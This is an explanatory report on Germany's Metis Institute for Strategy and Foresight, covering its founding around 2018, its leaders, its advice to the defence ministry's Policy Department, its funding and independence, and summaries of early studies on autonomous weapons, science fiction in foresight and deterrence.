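# The Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight: founding, mandate, funding and staff

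## How Metis was founded and who has led it

The Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight (Metis) is a small research and advisory institute at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The university is in Neubiberg, just outside Munich, and mainly educates officers for Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Metis researchers study international politics, advise the Federal Ministry of Defence and write short papers for policymakers, the Metis Studies, which are free to download. The political scientist Carlo Masala directs the institute. Metis is named after the Greek goddess of prudence and wise counsel. It defines its task as combining "continuous and scientifically rigorous research" with advice to the ministry's Policy Department.

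Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures in order to prepare decisions. Unlike forecasters, who try to predict which future will come, people who practise foresight assume that nobody can know this and ask which futures are plausible and what each would demand. Analysts at NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future forces, look for the root drivers behind visible trends and use them to build scenarios, which are reasoned descriptions of possible futures that planners use to test their plans. *Strategic Foresight* (2018), an issue of the German military ethics journal *Ethik und Militär*, adds that thinking about possible futures makes people reflect on where they themselves stand.

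*Science-Fiction und Vorausschau* (2019), a Metis Institute study of what science fiction can offer foresight, lists the Brexit referendum among recent shocks, along with the end of the East-West conflict, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the election of Donald Trump. Planners doing a foresight exercise in early 2016 would have described one Europe with Britain inside the EU and another with Britain outside it, rather than trying to predict the result. They would have worked out what each meant for, say, joint military missions, and looked for steps that made sense in both. They would then have had at least a draft plan on the morning after the vote.

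### The host university

The Universität der Bundeswehr München in Neubiberg belongs to the Federal Republic, whereas most public universities in Germany belong to one of the sixteen federal states. It falls within the remit of the Ministry of Defence, and Bavaria recognises it as a university. *Campus der Innovationen*, a university brochure from about 2022, explains that the university runs its own academic affairs, while the Bavarian science ministry and the Ministry of Defence share legal supervision. This allows the ministries to check whether the university follows the law, but not to judge its findings. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees the university's members freedom of research and teaching.

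Helmut Schmidt, then defence minister and later chancellor, proposed the university in Munich because he wanted future officers to take a civilian degree. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, approved the idea in May 1972, and teaching began on 1 October 1973, with a sister institution in Hamburg. Lenhard-Schramm and Stöckmann (2022) recount that conservative soldiers doubted that officers needed a university education, while academics accused the Bundeswehr of isolating itself from the public universities. The two schools have called themselves universities only since 1985. By January 2022 the Munich one had 3,825 students, about 13 per cent of them civilians, mostly from federal agencies.

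So the ministry that receives Metis's advice also helps supervise the university where the advisers work. Article 5 protects what the advisers research and conclude, but it is less clear about who chooses the questions when a ministry requests the work.

### Before Metis: a chair and a NATO connection

Masala was born in Cologne in March 1968 and spent the 1990s at the university there, first as a research assistant and from 1998 in a permanent academic post, according to a biography from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats. His 1996 doctoral thesis was on German-Italian relations between 1963 and 1969. In 2004 he moved to the NATO Defense College in Rome, the alliance's school for senior officers and officials, and in 2006 he became deputy director of its research division. He became professor of International Politics at the University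 of the Bundeswehr Munich, in Neubiberg, on 1 July 2007, according to *Prof. Dr. Carlo Masala*, a curriculum vitae on the website of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. He turned down an offer from the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt in 2016, and so was still in Neubiberg when Metis began.

Konstantinos Tsetsos, who now leads the institute's foresight work, was there nearly as long. He ran the university's Model United Nations group, in which students play out UN negotiations, from 2008 to 2020. He earned his doctorate there in 2014 and worked as Masala's research assistant.

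Masala and Tsetsos had ties to NATO in foresight, a subject that later became part of Metis's name. Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Strategic Foresight* describes an agreement between NATO's transformation command and the university's Center for Intelligence and Security Studies (CISS). The partners planned joint research on foresight and spotting crises early, partly using large amounts of data, and CISS was to help the command develop its methods. Students could do internships at the command's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. The agreement built on what the university calls an "already longstanding cooperation" of Masala and Tsetsos with the command.

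This cooperation may well be part of the origin of Metis, but the university's notice is undated and does not mention Metis. The command was working on foresight in those years. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Charting NATO's Strategic Course* (2023) describes a series of Strategic Foresight Analyses from 2013 to 2017 that fed into allied defence planning, but the university does not connect Masala or Tsetsos with that series. The agreement cannot predate 2018, when CISS was founded. If it dates from 2024 or later, when Masala ran CISS himself, the "longstanding" cooperation could have begun alongside Metis rather than before it. The evidence shows only that Metis's director and its head of foresight were already colleagues at the university, and that at some point they worked with NATO on foresight.

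### The founding date

No public founding notice for Metis is known, and the institute's description of itself gives no founding year. By contrast, when the degree programme connected with CISS began in January 2019, the Universität der Bundeswehr München issued a press release, *Nachrichtendienste und Bundeswehr starten gemeinsam Masterstudiengang* (2019), which quoted the federal government's commissioner for the intelligence services. The university's magazine then made the programme the lead story of a 2019 issue, which also had a separate article on CISS but, according to its contents list, none on Metis.

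That leaves indirect evidence, and nearly all of it points to 2018.

The best source is Metis Study No. 1, *Sicherheitspolitische Auswirkungen der Digitalisierung*, a paper by Frank Sauer on autonomous weapons. Its cover is dated February 2018. The imprint lists the web address metis.unibw.de and gives the publisher as "Metis Institut für Strategie und Vorausschau", the full German name. This is the earliest known use of the word "institute" for Metis. In a footnote, Sauer suggests a topic for "a later Metis study", so he was already thinking of a series.

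The text makes it unlikely that someone put an early date on a later paper. Sauer refers to a general's remarks at "this year's" Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians and military leaders that took place from 16 to 18 February in 2018. He also treats the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2 February 2018 as recent news. His quotation from the government's "current" coalition agreement fits the cover date slightly less well, because the wording is that of the agreement the parties published on 7 February but signed only on 12 March. Either he took the text as settled before it was signed, or he finished the paper some weeks after the date on the cover. A gap of a year or two would be much harder to explain.

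It is unclear when outsiders could first read the paper. The file has no upload date. It has an ISSN, the number under which libraries register a series, but not the date on which the institute obtained it. An imprint is also easy to add or revise when an old paper goes online, so the name and web address are weaker evidence than the text around them. A later study, No. 14, Sauer's *Science fiction and foresight* (2019), can be partly checked against an outside source. The German National Library's record for the English edition gives 2019 as the year of publication, which matches the October 2019 date on the German edition, although a cataloguer may have copied the year from the cover. This does not help date No. 1, and the launch date of the website is also unknown.

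Two other pieces of evidence fit a founding date of 2018. The Metis Institute's profile *Dr. Konstantinos Tsetsos* lists him as Head of Foresight "since 2018". The institute's *Events* page includes a 2018 meeting of the Strategy and Foresight Network on extremism, terrorism and radicalisation. This network meets in Berlin and brings together people from government, universities, business and civil society; Metis calls itself its co-organiser and co-host. The 2018 meeting was the network's fifth, and a 2019 meeting on climate change was its ninth, so the network must have begun in 2018 or earlier. But Metis may have joined a network that others started, so the numbering does not prove that Metis existed before 2018.

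No known document supports the founding date of around 2019 or 2020 that some people give, and the first study, Tsetsos's profile and the events list all point to an earlier one. People who give the later date may be remembering when Metis became visible. Its earliest listed event at the Munich Security Conference is from 2019, and if the first studies went to the ministry before they went online, most people would have first come across the institute around then. This explanation is a guess, but the earlier date does not depend on it.

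The safest claim is that Metis was at work by February 2018. The task had to be agreed, a subject chosen and the paper written before then, so preparations began around the turn of the year or in 2017. It is unclear whether the university or the ministry ever formally founded the institute. In her foreword to the university's brochure, President Eva-Maria Kern names six research centres, and Metis is not among them. A foreword need not list every centre, but the omission would fit an institute that began as a working arrangement around a professor and took on a formal identity over time.

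### Masala, Sauer and Tsetsos

An older copy of the Metis Institute home page lists Masala, Sauer and Tsetsos as the institute's leaders. All three remain in the leadership, which now also includes Elvira Rosert as head of strategy.

Masala holds several posts besides directing Metis. He has directed CISS since January 2024, according to a biography from the arts organisation Urbane Künste Ruhr; the computer scientist Uwe Borghoff and the law professor Jan-Hendrik Dietrich had led it from 2018. Masala also runs its master's programme in intelligence and security studies, which trains intelligence service staff and soldiers together, and heads a centre for crisis early warning, which aims to detect conflicts before they break out. Outside the university, according to the Bundesbank's curriculum vitae, he sits on the advisory board of the Federal Academy for Security Policy, the government's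 own school in the field, and is a permanent expert on the Bundestag's commission of inquiry into the Afghanistan mission. Because he advises the German state in several roles, it would be hard for an outsider to tell which of his advice counts as the institute's.

The name of his professorship has since changed. The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a think tank in Tallinn, has two versions of his biography. One lists him as Chair for International Politics, his 2007 title. The other, *Carlo Masala*, lists him as Chair for Security and Defence Studies, the newer title, which is closer to what he does at Metis. Both versions are marked as updated on 18 March 2025, so they don't show when the title changed.

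Frank Sauer, the head of research, works on how new technology affects security. He studied and earned his doctorate in Frankfurt, and his book *Atomic Anxiety* is about why the United States has not used nuclear weapons again. He later turned to autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without a human in control. In 2017 he wrote about these weapons and strategic stability with the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and in 2019 he contributed a chapter on how military AI affects nuclear risk to a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

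Much of his later writing concerns how states might regulate such weapons. ICRAC's *Frank Sauer* lists two articles he wrote with Rosert on the subject. In the first, from 2019, they put human dignity first among the reasons for a ban. In the second, from 2021, they compare the campaign against "killer robots" with earlier disarmament campaigns. In another 2021 paper, he calls multilateral regulation difficult, "yet imperative and feasible". According to the Metis Institute's profile *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*, his research with Rosert on the subject won the Bernard Brodie Prize in 2022.

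Sauer has taken a side in the debate over autonomous weapons. He has campaigned for limits on them while advising on a major weapons programme. *Frank Sauer*, a biography on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, counts him among the leading members of ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It also lists him as an expert on a commission for the responsible use of technology in the Future Combat Air System, the European fighter aircraft project. His first paper for Metis recommends that the Bundeswehr forgo fully autonomous weapons except for narrowly defined defensive systems.

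The date he became head of research is not public. He wrote for Metis from the first study on, but its imprint lists him only as the author and gives no post. The Red Cross biography lists him as head of research and "Dr. phil.", but not as Privatdozent, a title scholars can hold after qualifying for a professorship. He has had that title since February 2023, so he was probably head of research before then. He could have taken the post at any time between 2018 and 2022, but an earlier date seems more likely because Tsetsos dates his own post to 2018.

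Tsetsos studied war before he turned to foresight. His thesis, *Vengeance of the Melians*, offers a theory of how conflicts between very unequal opponents end. The title reverses an episode in Thucydides in which Athens destroys the small island of Melos after telling its people that the strong do what they can. He has since co-written a book on sea power and published on maritime security and future scenarios. His research fields also include hybrid warfare, political risk analysis and crisis management. He takes part in NATO and EU working groups and teaches in Berlin, in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, at the University of Plymouth and at two Greek military academies.

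Masala and Sauer also host the German defence policy podcast *Sicherheitshalber* with the analyst Ulrike Franke and the journalist Thomas Wiegold, and Sauer is a regular guest on television talk shows. Tsetsos appears on German and Greek television. In May 2026, for instance, he discussed the withdrawal of 5,000 American soldiers from Germany.

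## What Metis does for the Ministry of Defence and who pays for it

Metis has published very little about its work for the ministry. Alongside its research, the institute offers "problem-oriented, interdisciplinary counsel" to the Policy Department. It is also building a network of German and foreign partners "for Department Pol II 1, with a focus on strategic foresight". Through this network it arranges exchanges among soldiers, security policymakers and academics, and cooperation with countries that matter to German strategy. The institute's home page lists no other duties, and no known contract, statute or ministerial order sets out the mandate in more detail.

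### Pol II 1

"Pol" is the ministry's code for the Policy Department (Abteilung Politik), which handles security and defence policy, including arms control and relations with other states, NATO and the EU. The department has two sub-departments, Pol I and Pol II, each with several numbered units. Pol II 1 is a unit in Pol II, two levels below the department, although Metis calls it a "Department" in English.

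BMVg (2026), the ministry's organisation chart of 1 August 2026, lists the tasks of Pol II 1. The unit works on strategy, the foundations of "integrated" security and defence policy, individual topics within that policy, and the Bundeswehr's place in society. Integrated security is the government's term for using military, diplomatic, economic and civilian means together. Most other units in Pol II have narrower jobs. One deals with Eastern Europe, Asia and Oceania, for example, and another with the United Nations. Pol II 1 would be the most natural unit to handle a question that belongs to no single region or mission, such as how rivalry between the great powers might develop over twenty years. That makes it a plausible partner for Metis, although its title does not include the word "foresight".

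A copy of the home page from September 2025 has the same sentence about the Policy Department but doesn't mention the unit Pol II 1. The network was probably running before the home page described it, though, because the foresight workshop that Metis held in Athens in February 2026 was already the third in its series.

### The "Strategy Development Department"

London Speaker Bureau, an agency that offers Sauer as a speaker, instead says in his biography that he advises the ministry's "Strategy Development Department" ("Abteilung für Strategieentwicklung" in the German version). The ministry's charts from 2016, 2024 and 2026 contain no department of that name. The ministry did have a "Strategy and Operations" department in 2016, but its units dealt with military intelligence, operations and support for troops on missions, which is rather different from Metis's work.

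The name more likely comes from an old title of Pol II 1. BMVg (2016), the chart for November 2016, lists "Strategieentwicklung" (strategy development) as the unit's first task, and the title of the sub-department above it contains the same word. Metis published its first study fifteen months later, so its staff may well have got to know the unit under that title. BMVg (2024) shows that by April 2024 the unit had its present title, which has "strategy" instead of "strategy development". It is unclear when the title changed.

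Sauer's biography mentions a qualification he has held since February 2023, so someone revised the text after that and may have left the old name in. Calling a unit a "department" would not be unusual, since Metis does the same. If this explanation is right, the biography and the home page describe the same client.

The ministry's reorganisation of August 2025 cannot explain the difference, because BMVg (2024), the chart for October 2024, already uses today's title. In that reorganisation, his third since taking office, defence minister Boris Pistorius cut the number of departments from ten to eight, according to CASSIS's *Opinion piece from Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie at Anadolu Ajansı* (2025), a notice from a security research centre at the University of Bonn. The ministry kept the Policy Department, which appears with both its sub-departments in Die Bundeswehr's *Struktur des Bundesverteidigungsministeriums*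 (2025), an overview in an October 2025 magazine issue.

Table.Media's *BMVg* (2025) reported that the ministry would carry out the reform in three phases and could still adjust its sub-departments until 2026. The August 2026 chart is therefore the best guide to the current recipient, which is still the Policy Department and, for the network, Pol II 1. The department's new head, a Dr. Schäfer, took over from Jasper Wieck sometime after October 2025.

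### How the advice reaches the ministry

Most of Metis's public advice is in the Metis Studies, some of which go well beyond analysis. *Fight Tonight* (2026), the 47th in the series, takes its title from the idea that armed forces must be able to fight at any moment with whatever they have. It sets out two dimensions of this idea to derive proposals for the Bundeswehr, beginning with the readiness of personnel and equipment. Anyone can download the study, so the public can read the advice it gives the ministry.

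Metis involves officials in its work through workshops. The programme of the Athens meeting, Metis Institute's *Challenges to the rule-based international order* (2026), lists the German ministry as a partner and includes a talk by the ministry on maritime security in the Arctic. For the second day, Metis and the University of Plymouth planned a wargame in which three groups would work through a scenario and present their findings. The organisers hoped the meeting would produce material for further wargames, scenarios and policy papers. An earlier workshop, in July 2022, was about the EU, NATO and the National Security Strategy, which the government published the following year.

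Much less is known about advice given in private. Metis Institute's *Network* includes "policy consultations" among the network's activities, and Tsetsos advises the ministry on current and future international policy, according to his profile on the institute's website. Neither source indicates how often these conversations happen or who attends them. It is also unclear whether Metis writes confidential papers for the ministry. In an episode of Katja Diehl's podcast *She Drives Mobility*, probably from 2022, Masala said that he had two institutes working for the federal government, mainly on foresight. One relied heavily on data and AI, while the other did classic analysis "written on paper". The second is almost certainly Metis, but he did not say whether all of its analysis is published.

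It is also not known who can commission a study. The phrase "problem-oriented" counsel suggests that officials bring problems to the institute, but Sauer's footnote proposing a later study suggests that the authors have a say. Most likely the two sides agree on topics, perhaps informally. It is unclear whether other departments or other ministries can also ask for work.

The ministry has several sources of foresight besides Metis. A research group at the Fraunhofer institute FKIE has advised it on future technology since the early 1970s, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Defense Technology Foresight*. In 2019, the Bundeswehr's planning office, which reports directly to the ministry, had its own unit for analysing the future (Planungsamt der Bundeswehr, 2019). BMVg's chart from around April 2025 includes a staff section inside the ministry with strategic foresight among its tasks. Metis adds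 useful academic work on international politics. If the arrangement ended, the ministry would still have other suppliers, but Metis would lose the only client named in its mandate.

It is also unclear whether officials use any of this work. PD's *Strategische Vorausschau* (2026), a position paper from a consultancy for the public sector, argues that the German state has enough knowledge and foresight methods but lacks the incentives, organisation and processes to build them systematically into its decisions. PD is criticising the state in general, and Metis, which has a named unit as its partner, may do better than most. Showing that would take an example of a decision that officials changed because of Metis's work.

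### Funding

No budget figure, contract or number of posts is known for Metis. Its money could come from the university's basic funding, from ministry project funding, or from both.

The University of the Bundeswehr Munich gets its basic funding from the defence budget. This money pays for permanent staff and buildings, whatever the university's researchers are working on. BMVg's chart for 2016 shows that the ministry's budget officials handled the Bundeswehr universities under chapter 1413, together with the Bundeswehr's administration and military chaplains. A budget chapter that broad is unlikely to show what a handful of researchers cost, and the ministry may have rearranged it since.

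Project money pays for a particular task and usually runs out. For example, dtec.bw, the Bundeswehr's centre for research on digitalisation and technology, funds projects at the Bundeswehr's universities. It began 68 projects in 2020, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Forschungs- und Innovationsförderung der Bundesregierung bei Agenturen, Behörden, Hubs und Laboren* (2026), a government answer to a question from the Greens. A European recovery programme funds them until the end of 2026. No known document connects Metis with that programme or any other grant.

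Basic funding almost certainly pays Masala's salary, since he had been a professor at the university for more than ten years when the first study appeared, and on Diehl's podcast he called the professorship his main job. There is little evidence about who pays for everyone else. In September 2025 the Metis Institute listed three leaders and four researchers on its home page, but some of them may work part-time or have other duties at the university. The institute also has some money for outside help, or at least access to it, because a design studio produced the programme for the Athens workshop. London Speaker Bureau's biography of Masala describes what Metis gives the ministry as "consulting services". This could mean a paid contract, but a speakers' agency is a poor source on a public institute's accounts.

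Answers to parliamentary questions have not cleared the matter up. In the answer of January 2026, the government withheld recent funding figures for several bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the Bundeswehr's cyber innovation hub. It sent the figures to the Bundestag separately, marked for official use only, the lowest level of classification. It argued that the answers, taken together, could give opponents a picture of the armed forces' future capabilities. In an earlier answer, also in the Bundestag's papers, the government treated information on the ministry's research cooperation with universities in 2019 and 2020 the same way, and one of the questions left out the Bundeswehr's own universities.

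The agencies and hubs that the Greens named when they introduced their question all work on technology and innovation, and Metis was not among them. The government's refusal shows that it guards spending figures in this field, but not that it is hiding the budget of a small institute for political science. A member of parliament who asked about Metis by name might well get an answer.

### Independence

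Metis began printing a disclaimer in its first study in 2018. The English wording in *Zeitenwende* (2022), a Metis study of the "turning point" in German security policy after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, states that the "views expressed in Metis Studies are those of the authors" and not the opinion of the Bundeswehr, the ministry or the university. The disclaimer lets the authors recommend something the minister dislikes without the minister having to defend it.

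But the disclaimer covers only opinions. It doesn't tell readers who chose the topic, whether an official saw a draft, or who paid for the work. The studies also omit references. In the Metis Institute's first study, the German version of the notice lists people in ministries among the experts whom authors consult in background talks. An official could therefore supply a point for a study and later read it as outside advice. Readers can write to the authors about sources, though few probably do.

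There are good reasons to think that the researchers can speak freely. The constitution protects their research, and Masala had a chair and a reputation before Metis existed. Outside the institute, Sauer campaigns and, according to the ICRC, has been a senior adviser to an international panel on regulating autonomous weapons. In the first study, he recommended limits on these weapons to the client's own armed forces. The studies are also published openly, so other scholars can see when a study is biased in the ministry's favour.

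Metis advises one named client, which is part of the ministry responsible for Metis's university. The officials who receive its advice do not oversee the university, because the unit in charge of the Bundeswehr universities is in a different department, the one for expanding the forces. However, both departments report to the same state secretary, Nils Hilmer, who is also responsible for the budget. The universities' unit may take university matters directly to him.

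This overlap predates the reform, since Hilmer was already responsible for all three areas in October 2024. BMVg (2025), the ministry's rationale for the reorganisation, presents the concentration of duties as a strength because one person can match the growth of the forces with the funding for it. There is no sign that Hilmer takes any interest in Metis. Still, if the institute came into conflict with the Policy Department, the official above that department would also be above the university's overseers and its budget.

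If this dependence does any harm, it probably influences the choice of topics more than it leads to censorship. Researchers who hope to keep a client may avoid asking whether that client's last strategy failed, and nobody outside would notice a study that was never written. Junior staff would feel this pressure more than a professor with a permanent chair, especially if the ministry pays for their posts, which is unknown. This worry is inferred from how the arrangement is set up, not from any case of interference. Metis could address much of it by stating in each study who proposed the topic and who paid for the work.

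## The Metis Study and the first years of publishing, 2018 to 2021

A Metis Study is a short paper on a single subject in security policy, with a number and a month on its cover. Metis Institute's *The security-policy effects of digitisation* (2018), the English edition of Study No. 1, has a cover, four pages of text and an imprint. Later files have more pages but barely more text. Metis Institute's *Resilience* (2020), No. 21, has twelve pages, but only five contain any of the study's text. The rest are covers, a photograph, a list of earlier titles and the imprint. Each study opens with a summary of a few sentences, and any recommendations come at the end, so an official with little time can read just those parts.

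Going by the cover dates, the institute produced eight studies between February and October 2018, nearly one a month. The next thirteen took until November 2020, about one every two months.

Each study has a German and an English edition, and the two series have separate ISSNs. The Federal Office of Languages, an agency within the defence ministry's remit, translates the studies into English, so the ministry or the agency presumably pays some of the publishing costs. The editions differ in small ways. For instance, the German text of No. 1 lists the Netherlands among the allies with a written policy on autonomous weapons, but the English text omits it.

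The two editions have different Creative Commons licences, which are standard public permissions for reuse. Anyone may adapt or sell the English translation as long as they credit the source. Readers may share the Metis Institute's original German editions only unchanged and for non-commercial purposes.

### Sources without references

The authors write for "practitioners", people who make or carry out policy. They draw on scholarly literature, reports, press articles and conversations with academics, think tank analysts and policymakers. The English notice calls these conversations "expert interviews". The German word is *Hintergrundgespräche*, background talks, which German journalists use for conversations whose content they may report without naming the speaker. If the authors use the word in that sense, they could not cite officials who had talked to them on those terms, which partly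 explains why they leave out references. They probably leave out references to books and articles to save space, since a full set could easily add a page or two to a four-page paper.

In the second study, *The impact of climate change on the Arctic* (2018), Tsetsos writes that the Arctic holds 13 per cent of the world's oil reserves and about 30 per cent of its natural gas deposits, citing only "current studies and estimations". The numbers match a 2008 US Geological Survey estimate, but that estimate covered undiscovered oil and gas, a much less certain quantity than reserves. He also writes that about 75 per cent of the world's population lives within 100 kilometres of the sea. The United Nations usually puts it at about 40 per cent.

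Tsetsos's recommendations don't depend on either number, but a footnote would have let a reader catch both problems in a few minutes. As it is, the reader has to know the subject already or email the author, and an official who repeats the figure in a briefing has nothing to back it up.

The footnotes in the studies are mostly definitions and asides. When a footnote suggests further reading, it is usually another Metis Study. The main exception is No. 14, which ends with a reading list.

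### Interviews and a short story

The institute has also published interviews since at least March 2021, when Masala interviewed the defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, on camera for Metis Institute's *Climate change as a strategic challenge* (2021). They discussed where the Bundeswehr might have to deploy as the climate changes, its help after natural disasters in Germany, and what the EU's Green Deal means for European armed forces. The video has German and English subtitles. It is the third interview in its series, and no dates are known for the first two, so the format may be much older. The video is more useful for learning the minister's views than for seeing them tested, because Masala's institute advises the ministry she headed.

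Other interviews appear in print. In the Metis Institute's *The basis for resilience is awareness of the threat we face* (2023), Sauer talks to Hans-Ulrich Holtherm, a general in the medical corps who headed the health ministry's crisis team during the pandemic. The interview is No. 5, so the videos and printed interviews may share one numbering sequence. Its disclaimer also differs, attributing the views to the interviewee instead of the author. New videos appear "at irregular intervals", according to the institute's home page.

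No. 11 in the main series, from May 2019, is a short story called "Inhospitable" rather than a study. Sauer later cited it in a passage on fiction about climate change.

### Study No. 1: autonomous weapons

In February 2018 Sauer considered the autonomy of machines the most important future trend of the digital age. He thought people overestimated it because the word "intelligence" made them think of human abilities, while machine learning could recognise patterns only in narrowly defined tasks. He thought they also underestimated it, because even unintelligent systems could do a lot of damage, for example when algorithms on social networks distort public debate.

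Sauer's description of machine learning was fair for 2018 but is now out of date. A single general-purpose model can now write software, prove theorems and interpret photographs. He also expected that machine learning would soon need much less computing power and data. The methods did become more efficient, but developers used the gains to train far larger models. His warning about unintelligent systems holds up better because it didn't depend on how capable the machines were.

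The study then turns to weapons. Soldiers describe an attack as a targeting cycle with six steps: find, fix, track, select, engage and assess. Sauer, following an American directive and the Red Cross, calls a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it can go through the whole cycle without human control or supervision. The steps that matter most to him are selecting a target and engaging it, the "critical" functions. (He also calls these the last two phases, although "assess" comes after them in his own list. A ministry that turned his advice into rules would have to tidy that up.)

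By this definition, autonomous weapons were not entirely new. For decades, Patriot air defence batteries had been able to fire without human intervention. But they usually stay in one place, repeat pre-programmed actions and shoot at incoming munitions, not people. Sauer was interested in mobile weapons that operate for long periods in open, unpredictable surroundings. Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and attacks enemy air defence radars, was an existing example.

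He saw clear military advantages in such weapons. They could take over dull and dangerous jobs, and one soldier could direct a swarm of them. They would also not need a radio link, which delays every command and which an enemy can jam, hijack or use to locate the weapon. Sauer also reported the claim, made by some, that faster and more precise weapons would spare civilians, but noted that lawyers and robotics experts strongly disputed it.

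Sauer called it misleading to compare autonomous weapons with the homing missiles that armies already fire and cannot call back. A soldier sends a missile along a path, whereas a commander gives an autonomous weapon a mission, and the machine then selects what to attack, perhaps hours later. Sauer argued that nobody would bother to develop autonomous weapons if there were no real difference.

He went on to the risks for military operations:

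- **Law.** The law of war requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians and to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Sauer wrote that few if any technical experts thought a machine could do this. Image recognition was also easy to fool with manipulated inputs.
- **Responsibility.** Lawyers had no majority view on who would answer for an unlawful attack, and errors were unavoidable.
- **Dignity.** A machine that cannot reliably recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier may treat that person with a cruelty that is forbidden even in war.

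The strategic risks come from speed. An army that can act before its opponent has decided what to do has a large advantage, so each side has reason to make its forces more autonomous as the other does. Sauer compared the possible result to the "flash crashes" that happen when trading algorithms react to one another in ways nobody planned. Regulators can deal with a market crash, but in a "flash war" autonomous attacks and counterattacks could escalate before any human had time to step in.

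Nuclear weapons make this worse. Sauer's example was the Sea Hunter, an unmanned American ship then in testing. If such ships could follow submarines that carry nuclear missiles, other nuclear powers could no longer be sure they could strike back after an attack. He thought this was especially dangerous because Russia, and more recently the United States, had signalled that they might answer some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons.

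Sauer therefore recommended that the Bundeswehr use autonomy for navigation and target recognition, but keep the selection and engagement of targets under "meaningful human control". He wanted it to publish this as a policy, review it after five years, and include a narrow exception for defensive systems. He suggested limiting the exception to stationary systems that carry out a few pre-programmed actions, under extreme time pressure, against incoming fire and inanimate military objects. He also wanted research into how much a machine can support a human decision before that decision "loses its essence". Internationally, he recommended that Germany agree on good practice with its allies, push for a binding ban on selecting and engaging targets without human control, and explore ways to verify the ban.

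This is a careful position, but it gives up more than Sauer acknowledges. A drone that cannot fire until a human approves needs the radio link again, which can be jammed and adds delay. One soldier can still direct many drones, but they can attack only as fast as that soldier approves targets. These losses may be acceptable, though officials would have wanted some idea of how large they are.

Sauer's argument about speed also relies heavily on the international ban. If speed is as decisive as he says, a rival that drops human control gains an edge over a Bundeswehr that keeps it. A supervised drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which an inspector cannot see from the outside. Sauer knew that verification was a problem but left it for later.

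The war in Ukraine has since borne out what Sauer wrote about radio links. Both sides jam each other's signals, and some drones now steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a human has picked. These drones are hard to place in his scheme, because a human selects the target but may be unable to stop the attack. States had not agreed on a binding treaty by the end of 2025. Metis returned to the subject in *Artificial intelligence in the armed forces* (2024), Study No. 40, which also covers uses other than weapons.

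### Study No. 14: science fiction

Twenty months later Sauer wrote about the use of science fiction in foresight. He gave different reasons why recent shocks had surprised almost everyone. Political scientists lacked the theory to foresee the end of the East-West conflict. Pollsters misread voters before the Brexit referendum and Trump's election. Before 11 September 2001, the security agencies could not imagine that anyone would fly an airliner into a skyscraper.

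But Tom Clancy had imagined something close to it in his 1994 novel *Debt of Honor*, in which the target was the US Capitol. Sauer reported that American agencies had turned to writers more often since 2001, and that the French armed forces had announced in July 2019 that they would form a "Red Team" of four or five science fiction authors to think up future threats.

Sauer considered fiction a supplement to the usual methods of foresight, such as analysing trends and scenarios, for cases in which those methods fall short. Extending a trend into the future is useful but can mislead. In the 1960s, for example, people expected nuclear-powered cars, and in the 1970s they expected cities to empty as people moved to the countryside.

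He proposed two main uses for science fiction. The first is to play through possible futures without risk. H. G. Wells wrote about a nuclear bomb in 1914, and William Gibson about cyberspace in the early 1980s. The second is to help people decide which future they want. People may try to build what they find in science fiction; the communicator in *Star Trek*, for example, inspired the flip phone. Utopias offer a better society to work towards, and dystopias such as *1984* a disaster to avoid. In describing this second use, the German edition, unlike the translation, calls the ideas of science fiction "performative", meaning that they help bring about the future they describe.

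Sauer acknowledged that the list of fictional developments that never happened was probably much longer than the list of successes, and that only visions that come true "become predictions in hindsight". Fiction also reflects the mood of its time. Radioactivity, for example, stood for medical and technical miracles around 1900 but now makes people think of reactor accidents and nuclear war.

The first of these limits is more serious than Sauer makes it sound. Clancy's novel had been on sale for seven years by September 2001, and it did not help. The agencies had no way of telling which of thousands of stories deserved attention, and Sauer doesn't offer one. He also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which was nicknamed "Star Wars" and which Sauer himself says rested largely on wishful thinking. If fiction helped inspire it,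 fiction can mislead governments as well as prepare them.

The study ends with four reading recommendations. *Ghost Fleet*, by P. W. Singer and August Cole, is a thriller about a war between China and the United States, with endnotes on real military research. Linda Nagata's *Red* trilogy follows American soldiers whose equipment connects them to one another and to a remote command system. The others are the US Army's *Mad Scientist Laboratory* blog and H. Bruce Franklin's *War Stars*, a history of America's fascination with superweapons. All four are American, which is a narrow selection for German officials trying to widen their imagination, although Franklin's book is at least a useful corrective to the thrillers.

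AI appears in this study mainly as a theme of fiction. Sauer called the fear of losing control over advanced machines, familiar from the *Terminator* films, "more relevant than ever". Since then, leading AI researchers have begun to warn publicly that real systems pose the same danger.

### Other subjects

The early studies covered a wide range of subjects for such a small staff. In the Arctic study, Tsetsos expected no military action there for the time being but still proposed that Germany set up an Arctic brigade in close cooperation with Denmark and Norway. He pointed out that the government's 2016 defence White Paper did not mention the Arctic, which is fairly direct criticism of the institute's own client. In No. 8, *Great powers and digitisation*, Sauer (2018) examined the contest between the United States and China over data and computing and looked ahead to quantum computers. Other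 studies dealt with the military use of space (No. 13) and conventional arms control (No. 20).

In *Abschreckung im 21. Jahrhundert* (No. 16, 2020), a study of deterrence, Tsetsos argued that threatening retaliation works poorly against cyberattacks because the victim often can't tell whom to punish. A state might do better to show that it can absorb an attack and recover quickly, so that attacking it seems pointless. He called this "absorption dominance". In No. 21, a study of resilience from the same year, he illustrated it with Muhammad Ali's 1974 fight against George Foreman, in which Ali leaned on the ropes until Foreman had worn himself out, then knocked him out.

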